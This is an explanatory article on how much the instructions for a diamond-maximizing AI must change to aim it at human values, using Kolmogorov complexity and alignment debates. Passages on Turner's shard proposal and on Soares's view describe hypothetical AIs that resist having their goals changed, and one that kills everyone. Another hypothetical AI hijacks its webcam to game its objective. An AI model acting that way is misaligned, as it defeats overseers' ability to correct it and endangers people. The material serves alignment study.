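# How much must instructions for building an aligned AI change to switch its goal to human values?

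## What does it mean to retarget instructions for building an AI?

Retargeting an artificial intelligence (AI) means changing the instructions for building it so that the finished system pursues a different goal as reliably as it would have pursued the old one. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Researchers in that field disagree about the main difficulty. It may be building a machine that steadily pursues any chosen goal at all, in which case switching goals would be a minor change. Or human values may be so intricate that specifying them is a large part of the work. Asking how long an edit must be to switch the instructions from another goal to human values makes this disagreement more precise.

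Stephen Fowler, a master's student in physics at the University of Queensland, posed the question on the web forum LessWrong. Suppose you have a string of symbols, s, that contains instructions for building an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do roughly any intellectual work a person can do). The AGI is correctly aligned with the goal of turning as much of the universe as possible into diamonds. Fowler asked for the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, given s, of a string s′ that produces an AGI aligned with human values or some other suitable target. This is roughly the length of the shortest program that outputs s′ when given s as input.

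Fowler also specified how the string becomes a machine. A finite-state automaton, a device with a fixed number of internal states, reads the instructions and moves from state to state as it reads each symbol. At each step, its state determines what a robotic arm does, and the arm has a large stock of physical materials within reach. So s is a recipe for a physical object, including its hardware. If human engineers were to read the text, "make it care about people instead" might be a sufficient edit, because they would understand the words and work out the rest. The automaton can't interpret the text, so s′ has to contain either everything the new AI needs in order to have human values or a mechanical procedure by which the AI will acquire them.

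### Goals and alignment

The AI that s describes is a diamond maximizer, a hypothetical system that reliably creates as much diamond as is physically possible. The standard formal model of a goal is a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For a diamond maximizer, the number could be the total mass of diamond. An agent with a utility function calculates the probability-weighted average utility of each available action and takes the action with the highest average. To do this, it needs a world model, the part of an AI that represents its environment and predicts what will happen. In this textbook picture, only the utility function concerns diamonds, and the same world model and planning procedure would work equally well for any goal. A real AI might not be divided this way.

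The diamond example helps separate two meanings of "alignment." *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses "aimability" for making AI systems that do what their creators or users intend, whether or not the intention is good, and "goalcraft" for devising goals that lead to the best outcomes. In *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all”* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) restates his long-held view that the hard part is aiming powerful cognition at any goal at all, and that choosing the goal is the lesser problem. Fowler assumes that somebody has already worked out how to aim an AI at diamonds, and asks what work remains. That work includes more than goalcraft, because even people who had agreed on which values the AI should have would still need to express them in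 a form the machine could use.

### Measuring the length of a change

Kolmogorov complexity measures the information in a text by the length of the shortest computer program that prints the text and then stops. Writing U for a general-purpose computer and p for a program, the definition is

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }.

*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of a row of 10,000 ones, which is long but has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. The digits of π look patternless but also have low complexity, since a short program generates them. A string of coin tosses almost always has a complexity close to its own length, because no program that prints it is much shorter than one that quotes it in full.

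The conditional form, K(y|x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when it receives x as a free input:

K(y|x) = min { length(p) : U(p, x) = y }.

*Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) gives the example of sending a friend a string in as few bits as you can. If she already has a similar string, you can send a shorter message. If she already has the exact string, the message length is essentially zero, as *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) points out, because a trivial program can output its input unchanged.

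Suppose x is a string of a million decimal digits produced by rolling a ten-sided die, and y is the same string except that the digit at position 314,159 is 7 instead of 2. Each random digit carries about 3.3 bits, so a program that prints y without any input must be about 3.3 million bits long. A program that receives x as input only has to copy it and change that one digit. Specifying the position takes 20 bits and specifying the new digit takes four. The instruction to copy and replace takes a few dozen characters in an ordinary programming language, however long x is, so the whole edit takes a few hundred bits.

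Now let z be the string that results from replacing every digit d in x by 9 − d. All million digits have changed, yet the edit is about as short as before because one rule covers every position. If someone instead rolled the die again for half the positions, the edit would need more than 1.6 million bits. Conditional complexity measures the information in the new text that the old text does not supply, which depends little on how many characters differ. For the question about diamonds and human values, the amount of text that must change could therefore be misleading, since a short edit could change every line of the instructions.

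Many different strings would build an acceptable AI with human values, so the sensible quantity is the cheapest of them. If A is the set of all acceptable new instructions, then

retargeting cost of s = min { K(s′|s) : s′ in A }.

Three properties of Kolmogorov complexity limit what this number can mean. The first is that it depends on the programming language, though only up to a constant. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that a program in one language will run in another if you put a compiler in front of it, so the two measurements differ by at most the compiler's length. *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines* (2019) gives the same result for the conditional form. The constant hardly matters for long strings, but it might for a single pair of strings, and Grünwald and Vitányi warn that a bare statement of one object's complexity is "not very meaningful". Someone could devise a language in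 which a single symbol stood for a full specification of human values, and retargeting would then take one symbol. An informative answer requires choosing an ordinary language beforehand, one without human values built in, and not making much of small differences.

Nobody can compute the number in general, either. Suppose a program could calculate K for any string. You could then write another program that searches for the first string with a complexity of at least a billion bits and prints it. This second program would consist of the calculator, a short search loop and the number one billion, which takes about 30 bits to write. If the calculator is of any reasonable size, the whole thing is far shorter than a billion bits. But it prints a string that, by assumption, no program shorter than a billion bits can print. (For a larger calculator, choose a larger number.)

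People can find upper limits, because the shortest program that works can be no longer than any program known to work. Lower limits are much harder to find. Shen presents Gregory Chaitin's theorem that a formal mathematical theory whose theorems are all true cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds a certain constant. Shen roughly estimates that this constant is at most 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes, for most natural choices. The same reasoning applies when the old instructions are already given. Someone who thinks retargeting takes a short edit could in principle prove it by producing one that works, but no such proof is available that a particular s′ requires a very long edit. Anyone who thinks it does has to argue from what human values are like or from how AIs work.

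Third, the definition sets no limit on running time. A thousand-bit program counts as a thousand bits even if it would run for longer than the age of the universe. This is convenient for mathematicians, but it is a serious omission for anyone who wants to know whether retargeting is practical.

### Which instructions, and how well aligned?

One reader replied to Fowler that the answer depends heavily on the specific instructions, since some ways of building an AI would be easier to retarget than others. The reader wrote that it also depends on what "correctly aligned" covers, including whether the AI is perfectly robust, in what share of possible universes it would fail to finish the conversion, how far it would get, and in what ways it would fail. The reader also asked how compressed the text is.

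The point about specific instructions is clearest when we compare source code that states a goal explicitly, a recipe for training an AI, and the weights of a trained AI (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour).

Source code with an explicit goal is the case closest to the textbook picture. One function takes a predicted outcome and returns the amount of diamond in it, and the rest of the program uses that function to choose actions. To retarget the AI, you replace the function. The change is about as long as the new function, including whatever connects its terms to the AI's world model. The reply to Fowler mentioned a hypothetical later version of QACI, a scheme of roughly this type, and the reader added that QACI had not yet reached a first version. Leake and Persson's *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal* defines mathematically the goal that an AI under the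 scheme would pursue.

Developers of today's leading systems choose an architecture, data and a training procedure, and the behaviour comes from training rather than from a goal written as a function of this sort. Alex Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* proposes building a diamond-making AI this way. It starts with a large model that has already learned concepts for things in the world from images, text and other data. Turner would then train a robot to imitate people, first in simulation and then in reality. Both the model's original training data and the demonstrations would have more diamond-related content than usual, and some demonstrations would show people moving towards diamonds. No line in such a recipe states the goal, so retargeting it would mean supplying different data, or a rule for selecting or generating that data, and relying on training to turn the data into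 the intended goal. The number of bits this takes is hard to guess, because a rule for filtering existing data could be very short but a large set of new human demonstrations would not be.

With finished weights, the edit could still be short, even though the text is billions of numbers and nobody has labelled any of them "diamond". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines a quantity very close to the size of the edit needed for retargeting, namely the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it can use a model's weights without counting them towards its length. For language models, a few kilobytes were often enough for tasks in mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions. A score on such a task is much weaker than a goal that an AGI would hold to in every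 situation, so the result shows that short edits can do a lot to a trained model, but is weaker evidence about whether they could give it new values.

Because the definition ignores running time, an edit program that is given a training recipe can carry out the training, obtain the weights and patch them. So if the recipe fixes every random choice, the shortest program that retargets it is at most a constant longer than the shortest one that retargets the weights. The reverse need not hold, since the training data may be impossible to recover from the weights. In practice, retargeting the recipe can easily be harder than retargeting the weights, because someone with only the recipe would first have to pay for the training run.

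A looser standard for "correctly aligned" admits more strings to the set A, so the smallest change needed to reach a string in A either shrinks or stays the same. Vergara-Browne and colleagues fix the score before they measure, and they note that 90% accuracy on a task may take far less information than 100%. Any figure for how much the instructions must change is therefore incomplete without a stated standard. The definition of retargeting sets one by requiring the new AI to be as reliable about human values as the old one was about diamonds, which is demanding if the old one was close to perfect.

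Compressing the instructions with an ordinary program would make the edit only slightly longer, by a fixed amount, because the edit could unpack them, make the change and pack them again. But the shortest text that builds a diamond maximizer contains only what making diamonds requires, so the edit would have to add anything needed only for human values.

### Few bits, little searching, little computing

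Someone who says that retargeting is easy may mean that the edit takes few bits to write, little work to find, or little computation to carry out. Fowler's measure counts only the bits, and an edit that takes few bits can still take a prohibitive amount of work to find and a prohibitive amount of computation to carry out.

A short program can require a great deal of computation to run. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned without human games, from only the rules of the game and a learning algorithm, both simple to describe. The resulting models are large and play at a superhuman level. Since a short program could in principle regenerate the weights by repeating the training, their Kolmogorov complexity is low, and by that measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues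 think that conclusion is wrong, and they propose epiplexity, a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Similarly, an edit that retargets an AI might be short, such as "Discard these weights and train again by the following recipe", but this one would require as much computation as building a new AI.

With encryption, the search for the key is infeasible. Modern cryptography relies on functions that, as far as anyone knows, are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Suppose someone encrypts a long file with a secret 256-bit key. Given the encrypted file, the original has a conditional complexity of little more than 256 bits, because the key and a standard decryption program are enough to recover it. Decryption is quick with the key, but someone without it would have 2²⁵⁶ possible keys to try.

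Short edits to an AI might be easier to find than cryptographic keys, and for language models they evidently are. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues say they count only the length of the final program, not the procedure that produced it. That procedure typically trains on examples from the task, and a scoring rule then measures how good the result is. For school mathematics, the scoring rule is a list of correct answers. A search for the edit that installs human values would need an equivalent scoring rule and a way to test candidates without building an AGI from each one to see what it did.

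## What would a working diamond maximizer already have solved?

An edit only has to add what s lacks, so its length depends on which parts of the problem s already solves. Fowler assumes we have s, although nobody knows how to write it. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had posed a version of that task as an open problem in *Diamond maximizer* (2015): specify a program that would be a diamond maximizer if it ran on a large enough computer.

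The computer can be far larger than anyone could build, which removes difficulties that are only about speed or memory. Someone who knew a brute-force method of making diamonds, such as predicting the result of every possible plan and choosing the best, could write it down. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can write down such a method, and that creating something more valuable with limited computing power must be harder still.

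He chose diamond because its definition seems precise. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has, and it counts as diamond while it has covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend in this state:

U(history) = sum, over all carbon atoms, of the time each one spends with bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms.

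The definition also covers a few things that aren't diamond. For example, the central atom in a molecule of neopentane, a gas, has four carbon neighbours. But only one in five of that molecule's carbon atoms qualifies, compared with nearly all of them in a large diamond, so an agent maximizing U would still prefer diamond. Yudkowsky asks only that nothing unlike diamond gets the highest score.

The page said three other carbon atoms instead of four until a reader named Malcolm Ocean queried it. A carbon atom in graphite has three carbon neighbours, so a machine that followed the first version perfectly would have filled the universe with graphite or something like it. When an agent has this kind of explicit goal, changing it from graphite to diamond takes a one-word edit.

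### What the simple goal avoids

With a goal like this, the designer doesn't have to convey anything as intricate as human values. The designer also has less reason to fear what Yudkowsky calls an unforeseen maximum, where the highest-scoring outcome is something nobody thought of, or edge instantiation, where that outcome is such an extreme version of the request that it loses what people wanted. The problem is still extremely hard without these complications, so Yudkowsky concludes that the difficulty of alignment can't come only from the complexity of value, the thesis that human values have no short direct description.

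Much of what remains concerns the agent itself. An agent that can rewrite its own program needs reflective stability, meaning it will still pursue diamonds after any changes it makes to itself. It also has to reason as part of the world it acts on. Standard mathematical models put the agent outside its environment, exchanging only signals with it, and an agent built that way might drop an anvil on its own hardware without expecting this to affect its later choices. Any machines it builds to help or succeed it must make diamonds too. Because it may meet other agents that can predict its decisions, it needs a decision theory suited to such cases. Even with an enormous computer, it will be uncertain about mathematical facts it hasn't proved.

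None of these difficulties is specific to diamond. A method for ensuring that a successor produces diamond would probably also work for graphite. It may work less well for human values, because people revise their values when they think about them. An AI with human values might have to let its goal develop, whereas a diamond maximizer can keep one definition forever. If s keeps the goal stable by freezing it, replacing the goal might not be enough.

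Yudkowsky also describes a simpler, "unreflective" diamond maximizer. Its program runs on a computer of unlimited power that sits outside the physical world and exchanges only inputs and outputs with it. The agent therefore can't damage or rewrite itself, and it meets no agents that predict its decisions. The main remaining difficulty is plausibly ontology identification, which means linking a goal stated in our concepts to a world model whose concepts we don't know in advance.

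### Finding diamond in an unfamiliar world model

An agent's ontology is the set of things its world model treats as existing, such as atoms or fields. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) points out that an agent's goal may refer to things in its ontology. If the agent replaces that ontology with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined, and the agent can't plan towards it until something resolves this "ontological crisis".

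Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a companion to Yudkowsky's page, uses diamond to explain the difficulty. It starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computer program that could be generating its sensory inputs and rewards. Suppose you want AIXI to maximize diamond instead of reward. A program that correctly predicts the signal from AIXI's webcam may well contain a detailed model of the world, but there is no general rule for finding the carbon atoms in that model. You know only what the program's outputs mean. If you asked for webcam images of diamonds, AIXI could take control of the webcam and show it pictures.

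You could avoid this by fixing the ontology in advance. A hypothetical variant, AIXI-atomic, considers only universes made of the indivisible atoms of physics around 1900. Each hypothesis represents a carbon atom as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The goal is then easy to write as the number of type-6 objects with exactly four other type-6 objects on their lists. AIXI-atomic takes the action with the highest expected count.

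Real atoms have parts, but all of AIXI-atomic's hypotheses describe universes made of indivisible atoms. So when it sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics, it can't conclude that carbon atoms are nuclei with electrons around them. The simplest explanation it can express is that a gigantic computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the webcam. It therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that contains this computer. It isn't obvious what the agent would do to our world as a result, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds here.

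Allowing the agent to believe in quantum physics wouldn't be enough. Suppose it considers both kinds of universe, but its utility function recognises only indivisible carbon and so gives every quantum universe the same score, c. Then for any action a,

expected utility of a = P(atomic) × (expected diamond from a, if atomic) + P(quantum) × c.

If the agent's actions don't affect which kind of universe it is in, the second term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice. Even if the agent were 99.9999% sure that the universe is quantum, its actions would depend only on the remaining one-in-a-million chance that it isn't. Arbital's page notes that an agent that gives quantum universes zero probability behaves exactly like one that is indifferent to what happens in them.

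A sensible agent would redefine carbon as a nucleus with six protons and carry on. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and says no one has even a candidate formula for it. Rebinding can also involve a choice about what to value. Carbon-14 forms the same kind of bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Yudkowsky's definition explicitly includes it, but an AI whose goal was written before anyone knew about neutrons would have to decide whether it counts. Arbital compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which share some but not all of people's brain structures and abilities. A goal that refers to people would presumably raise many more such cases than one that refers to carbon.

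The problem can arise without new physics. A realistic AI would model the world at several levels of detail, thinking about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. It would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered physics more fundamental than quarks, and this change alone could break the link between its goal and its representation of diamonds.

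The page sketches several possible solutions, which would leave different amounts of work for someone replacing diamond with human values. One is to restrict the AI to a modelling language whose categories people can look up. Diamond might then be Category #803,844, and retargeting could mean changing that number, if a suitable category for human values existed and someone knew which it was. Another is to describe the structure of diamond and have a program search the world model for whatever matches, repeating the search each time the model changes. The search program might be reusable, but nobody has a comparable structural description of human values. A third is to define diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds, but a new goal would then need new examples. If a search finds several candidates, the AI could ask its programmers which one they meant, though it would first have to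 locate the programmers in its world model. So s could handle diamond perfectly using a method that doesn't transfer to human values.

A commenter on the page thought the problem came largely from the choice of example. Because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to specify a model of the world by hand and say what diamond is in it, which the commenter considered a dead end even for diamond. An AI that learned from perception what the word "programmer" refers to could use the same mechanism to update its understanding when its model of physics changed. The commenter still agreed that getting an agent to care about things in the outside world is a real problem. If the objection is correct, a transferable s is more likely, because an AI that learns what its goal refers to doesn't need a hand-built link for each concept.

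### Aiming at anything at all

Soares thinks aiming an AI is most of the alignment problem, and in his 2023 MIRI essay he explains that this challenge includes giving the AI a goal slot, a separable part that fixes its goal. By default, he expects the first minds people build to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no distinct goal, whose eventual behaviour depends on how they resolve their internal conflicts. Giving such a mind even a rough goal slot that stays stable while the mind reflects on itself would require a mastery of how minds work, which Soares thinks people are very unlikely to gain if they simply pursue whatever method produces a mind. He says the diamond problem was one attempt to draw researchers' attention to this challenge.

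If Soares is right, whoever has s has already solved most of the problem, since s produces an AI that keeps pursuing its goal. He also expects that a mature superintelligence will eventually organise itself around a particular goal, and that by then it won't let anyone change that goal. Someone editing s avoids this obstacle because they change the text before any AI exists to resist.

But s might work without having a separate part that specifies the goal. It could build a messy AI that reliably settles on diamonds once it becomes coherent. Retargeting s would then mean finding a different messy AI that settles on human values, and s might be little help with that. Soares's claim is also about how hard the research is, not how long the edit is. He presents his essay as a clarification of his view and doesn't argue for it there.

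The essay that contrasts aimability with goalcraft makes the stronger claim that the methods for aiming an AI hardly depend on the goal. It compares this to designing a car's engine, which is mostly separate from deciding where to drive. One reader replied in the same 2023 discussion that aimability and goalcraft conflict, because keeping an AI predictable means giving it only the information its task requires, while an AI that is supposed to bring about good outcomes needs to know a great deal about the world. This objection is reasonable for an AI that paints cars but weaker for one that converts planets into diamond, which would need to understand most of the world anyway, including the people who might try to stop it.

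Another participant, an engineer, asked why anyone would give an AI an open-ended goal like maximizing diamond when it could instead lay out a diamond factory, order the equipment and supervise construction as separate tasks. The reply was that MIRI also imagines a sensible developer working in small steps like these, and that nobody is supposed to build a diamond maximizer. Solving the problem would show that researchers were less confused about how to direct an AI. If so, s would be valuable mainly for the understanding needed to write it, but Fowler's edit program receives only the text.

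### Turner's training proposal and Soares's answer

In 2022 Turner suggested that fairly ordinary training might be enough to produce an AI that makes a lot of diamonds. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* proposes training a pretrained robot further with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a reward. The robot would get a reward for approaching a diamond and a penalty for approaching a sapphire, some chairs or a shiny white object. Turner expects this to build a "diamond shard", his term for a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. The shard would use the concept of diamond that the robot already has, so nobody would need to define diamond exactly.

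The tasks then become harder, from walking up to a diamond to winning simulated games of chess and solving real mazes, always with a diamond at the end. To discourage the AI from settling for a few diamonds, the trainers offer it gambles. It gets a penalty for choosing two certain diamonds and a reward for choosing a 50% chance of five, which is worth two and a half on average. Eventually the AI understands its own training. In Turner's story, it now avoids changes that would make it care less about diamonds, because it predicts that such changes would lead to fewer of them. Its various shards settle on a stable combined goal in which diamonds have the largest share. (In this story the AI also kills everyone, which Turner allows because the exercise tests only whether it ends up making diamonds.)

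In *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Soares (2022) doubted nearly every step. If the training is only about diamonds, he argued, it produces an unintelligent robot that moves towards them. If it includes tasks that require thinking, the rewards will also strengthen goals about understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The AI might come to care about glittering things, or about being near diamonds rather than how many exist. Even a strong diamond shard might not survive reflection. He gave the example of people who couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one after another but could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency could conclude that they should care more about distant people or less about nearby ones.

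Turner replied that his curriculum already included tasks that require thinking, and he agreed that the AI would develop other shards. But if the diamond shard had most of the influence when the AI settled its values, he saw no reason for the AI to accept a plan that led to no diamonds. Another commenter thought influence during ordinary tasks might be the wrong thing to look at. The shards closest to the AI's planning, such as a drive to do science or acquire power, might have an advantage because the AI uses planning to reflect on its values.

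Some commenters looked for evidence in humans, whom evolution shaped to reproduce by giving them many separate desires. One pointed out that people with more education and income tend to have fewer children, often because they pursue other things they want. Another replied that many people with access to contraception and education still choose large families. The analogy is loose, but on this mixed evidence humans look more like an AI that makes a fair amount of diamond than one that maximizes it.

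According to Soares, the diamond problem asks for an AI that definitely optimizes for one simple thing, so a system that makes some diamond while spending much of its resources on other things doesn't solve it. Turner said he hadn't claimed to solve that problem. His proposal therefore wouldn't supply the s in Fowler's question unless "correctly aligned" has a looser meaning. With that looser meaning, replacing diamonds with sapphires would be easy because the trainers could swap the objects and the rewards, but for human values they would have no object to put at the end of the maze.

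A later commenter on Soares's essay argued that language models have made one part of the problem, ontology identification, easier. The commenter reasoned that these models already encode diamond's crystal structure, isotopes and price, and that together such facts should be enough to locate diamond in almost any other world model. The comment compared this to finding Newton's physics inside relativistic quantum theory, where it appears as the approximation for large, slow objects. But the commenter acknowledged that training might still produce an AI that pursues a distorted estimate of the amount of diamond, so aiming the AI at diamond could remain hard.

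### Is diamond any easier than human values?

Turner also thinks the diamond problem is a poor simplification. He called it a "seriously mistaken subproblem choice" in his reply to Soares, because an agent that settles on maximizing one familiar quantity is probably extremely hard to produce and unlike the minds that training tends to create. He thinks assuming unlimited computing power makes it worse, because it encourages researchers to picture an agent that searches all possible plans for the one with the highest score, a design he considers basically impossible to align. He would like to see an aligned AI that helps people as one of several goals and doesn't maximize anything perfectly.

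Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented on Yudkowsky's page that he liked the example but was sceptical that it was much easier than the problem people really care about.

Both doubts are about whether researchers should spend time on diamonds, and they have different implications for someone who already has s. If Christiano is right that the two problems are about equally hard, and they are hard for the same reasons, then s already solves most of the problems in building an AI with human values. Turner's objection suggests that the reasons may differ. Much of the difficulty of writing s might then come from making an AI pursue a single quantity, which the AI he wants doesn't need to do, and almost all the work of teaching an AI to help people could remain. Turner doesn't expect this for the kind of training he proposes. He wrote in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*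 that replacing human values with diamonds was a real simplification, but that he doesn't think a similar story for human values would be fundamentally harder.

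## How many bits must change, in theory?

Nobody yet knows whether a diamond maximizer would contain most of what an AI with human values needs, or very little of it. Algorithmic information theory can't settle that, but it does limit how the length of the edit can relate to the complexity of the two AIs. The retargeting cost is the length of the shortest edit that gives an acceptable s′. That s′ may not be the simplest acceptable program, or the one engineers would write from scratch.

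The bounds below are short derivations that apply standard identities to Fowler's question, and they don't come from the alignment literature. Shen proves the identities in his survey, and the standard textbook is Li and Vitányi's *An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*.

### Starting from scratch or filling a slot

The edit never has to be much longer than the shortest program that writes an aligned AI from nothing. You can give that program s as an input and have it ignore s, so

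K(s′|s) ≤ K(s′) + c,

where c is the length of the instruction to ignore the input. This constant is small and doesn't depend on s or s′. Even if s contains nothing useful, having it does no harm.

A much better bound applies if s has a goal slot, though researchers dispute whether real AIs would have one. Suppose the slot contains a goal text g, and the AI would be acceptable with another text, g′, in its place. The edit copies s up to the slot, writes g′, skips the old goal and copies the rest:

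K(s′|s) ≤ K(g′|s) + (bits for the slot's position) + (bits for the length of g) + c.

Specifying a position in a text of 10 billion bits takes 34 bits, because 33 bits can distinguish only about 8.6 billion positions. Specifying the old goal's length takes at most another 34. Everything except the new content comes to a few hundred bits, as with the single changed digit in a million. Doubling the length of s would add only two bits.

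The slot could also be split into pieces. Listing a thousand positions in the same text takes about 25,000 bits, or three kilobytes. If human values take megabytes to specify, the list of positions is a negligible part of the edit.

That leaves K(g′|s), the length of the new goal given s. This goal can use anything in s. If the diamond maximizer's world model includes a good understanding of people, g′ can refer to it, but if the model covers little beyond chemistry, g′ has to include the missing information about people.

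### The least an edit can cost

One way to write s′ is to write s and then apply the edit. The shortest program for s′ can't be longer than those two steps together, so K(s′) is at most K(s) + K(s′|s), plus a little for joining the two programs. Rearranging gives

K(s′|s) ≥ K(s′) − K(s) − (logarithmic terms).

The logarithmic terms count the bits needed to mark where one program ends and the next begins. Shen's method puts the length of the first program in front, written in binary with every digit doubled, followed by the marker 01. For a 10-megabyte program, this prefix takes 56 bits.

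Suppose the simplest acceptable AI takes 10 megabytes to describe and s takes 9. Then even the best edit must supply at least about 1 megabyte. If s is more complex than the simplest acceptable AI, the bound is negative and doesn't limit how small the edit can be.

Arbital's *Complexity of value* makes a similar comparison, suggesting that building a nice AI might not be especially hard if an AI that optimizes for what people value were "scarcely more complex" than a diamond maximizer. But two programs can be equally complex and have nothing in common. For example, two separate records of a million coin tosses have almost the same complexity, yet someone who has one still needs about a million bits to write the other. The edit is short only if s contains most of the information in s′, which equal complexity doesn't guarantee.

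There is also a relation between an edit and its reverse. Andrei Kolmogorov and Leonid Levin proved that, up to logarithmic terms, describing a pair of strings takes the same number of bits whichever string you describe first:

K(s) + K(s′|s) ≈ K(s′) + K(s|s′).

This is symmetry of information. It follows that

K(s′|s) − K(s|s′) ≈ K(s′) − K(s),

so moving to the simpler program is always cheaper. If s takes nine megabytes, s′ takes 10 and they share eight, then switching from diamonds to human values takes two megabytes and switching back takes one.

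The proof works by counting. Suppose the pair (s, s′) takes a bits to describe. At most about 2ᵃ pairs can be described in a bits or fewer. Suppose s is the first member of 2ᵇ of them, so that it has 2ᵇ partners. Given s, we can list its partners and identify s′ by its position in the list, which takes b bits. At most 2ᵃ⁻ᵇ strings can have that many partners, so we can identify s by its position in a list of those strings, which takes a − b bits. Describing s and then s′ therefore takes no more than a bits, apart from the logarithmic terms.

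### What a program could do with unlimited time

To make those lists, you have to run every short program for as long as it takes. *Two heads are better than two tapes*, a paper on abstract computing machines, states that symmetry of information "says nothing at all" about how much computation it takes to get either string from the other.

The number of bits that must change also doesn't measure running time. A short program could simulate a universe from simple physical laws, wait for something like people to evolve, and work out what they value. Yudkowsky raises a version of this as a caveat in Arbital's article. Suppose a 100-state Turing machine, an idealized computer with a table of simple rules and an endless tape, could find human values by simulating evolutionary histories. It might create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species before reaching one similar to humanity.

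If its tape uses two symbols, such a machine has 200 rules. Each rule needs one bit for the symbol to write, one for the direction to move and seven for the next state, so the whole machine takes 1,800 bits, or 225 bytes. If the edit also had to identify the right species by number out of a hundred billion, it would need another 37 bits.

Yudkowsky mentions this hypothetical machine in order to exclude it, because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would involve what he calls mindcrime, harm to the conscious beings inside a simulation. He treats the thesis that human values are complex as a claim about what "viable and acceptable" methods can achieve. So the thesis could be true in his sense even if Fowler's retargeting cost were only a few hundred bytes.

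Unlimited time might also make s very simple, because a simulated civilization could write it. K(s) and K(s′) might then both be a few thousand bits. At that size, the choice of programming language, which changes complexities by a constant, could matter as much as the difference between diamonds and human values. The bounds would still hold, but we couldn't learn much about either goal from them.

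### Adding a time limit

The standard remedy is to count only programs that finish soon enough. Lee and Romashchenko (2005), in *Resource Bounded Symmetry of Information Revisited*, give the definition

Kᵗ(y|x) = min { length(p) : U(p, x) = y within t steps },

where t may depend on the combined length of x and y. Allowing more steps can only make the shortest program shorter or leave it unchanged, and Shen shows that this time-limited complexity eventually falls to the unlimited one. For a fixed t it is also computable, at least in principle. You run every program up to a certain length for t steps and see which ones succeed.

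With a time limit t, the answer to Fowler's question depends on t, and fewer bits are needed as t increases. A sensible value for t might be the computation that the developers of s could afford, or ten times as much. That limit excludes the machine that reruns evolution but allows a program to copy s, fill in a goal and perhaps do some further training.

Most of the bounds still hold with small adjustments to the time allowed. Ignoring s takes no time, copying it is quick, and running the program for s and then the edit takes about as long as the two times added together. However, Lee and Romashchenko report an earlier result that symmetry of information fails for programs with a reasonable time limit (one that grows as a fixed power of the length of the text) if one-way functions, the hard-to-reverse functions used in cryptography, exist.

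Suppose f is a one-way function and f(x) = y. A short, fast program gets from x to y by computing f. If an equally short, fast program got from y back to x, an attacker could find it by trying all the short programs in turn, and f wouldn't be one-way. So with a time limit, getting from y to x takes many more bits than getting from x to y. Without a time limit it takes very few, because a simple program can try every possible x until f gives y.

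In *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*, Hirahara, Lu and Nanashima (2024) proved, roughly, that when programs may use random numbers, symmetry of information holds for most pairs of strings that a fast process can generate if and only if there are no one-way functions. If one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe, knowing which of two AIs is simpler isn't enough to know which conversion needs shorter instructions in practice. One AI might be easy to convert into another of equal complexity but hard to convert back.

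### How much information is in human values?

None of these bounds gives a figure for the complexity of the new goal. *Just How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, an essay on LessWrong, estimates the complexity of human values at between 10⁸ and 10¹² bytes (100 megabytes to a terabyte).

The essay first considers unlimited computing power. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and at two bits each that comes to roughly 775 megabytes. To this the author adds the genomes of enough crops to support a farming society, the table that relates genes to proteins, and data about the Earth's climate and chemistry, which brings the total to around 10 gigabytes. A large enough computer could then simulate whole societies, and researchers could study the simulated people until they understood human values as precisely as they liked. (The author sets aside the suffering of the people in the simulation.)

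The author thinks this estimate could be 10 or 100 times too high, because most DNA that doesn't code for proteins probably has little effect, and some of the rest is predictable from the fact that it belongs to a viable intelligent species. But the simulation would also need a description of a living cell, since DNA does nothing by itself, and this would add to the total.

The upper bound of 10 gigabytes is compatible with a range that extends to a terabyte, a hundred times more, because the two assume different amounts of computation. The upper bound relies on the genome, a compact description that would take more computation to unpack than anyone could supply. The range is for information in a form that an AI only slightly more capable than people could use. A description that can be used within a time limit can be much longer than the shortest one.

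For the top of the range, the author imagines a bookcase of a hundred textbooks on each of a hundred subjects, including medicine, ergonomics, sociology and ecology. At a thousand pages per textbook, the collection takes about 100 gigabytes, or perhaps a terabyte with plenty of illustrations. It is meant to contain whatever an AI might need in order not to "kill, damage, or silence humans".

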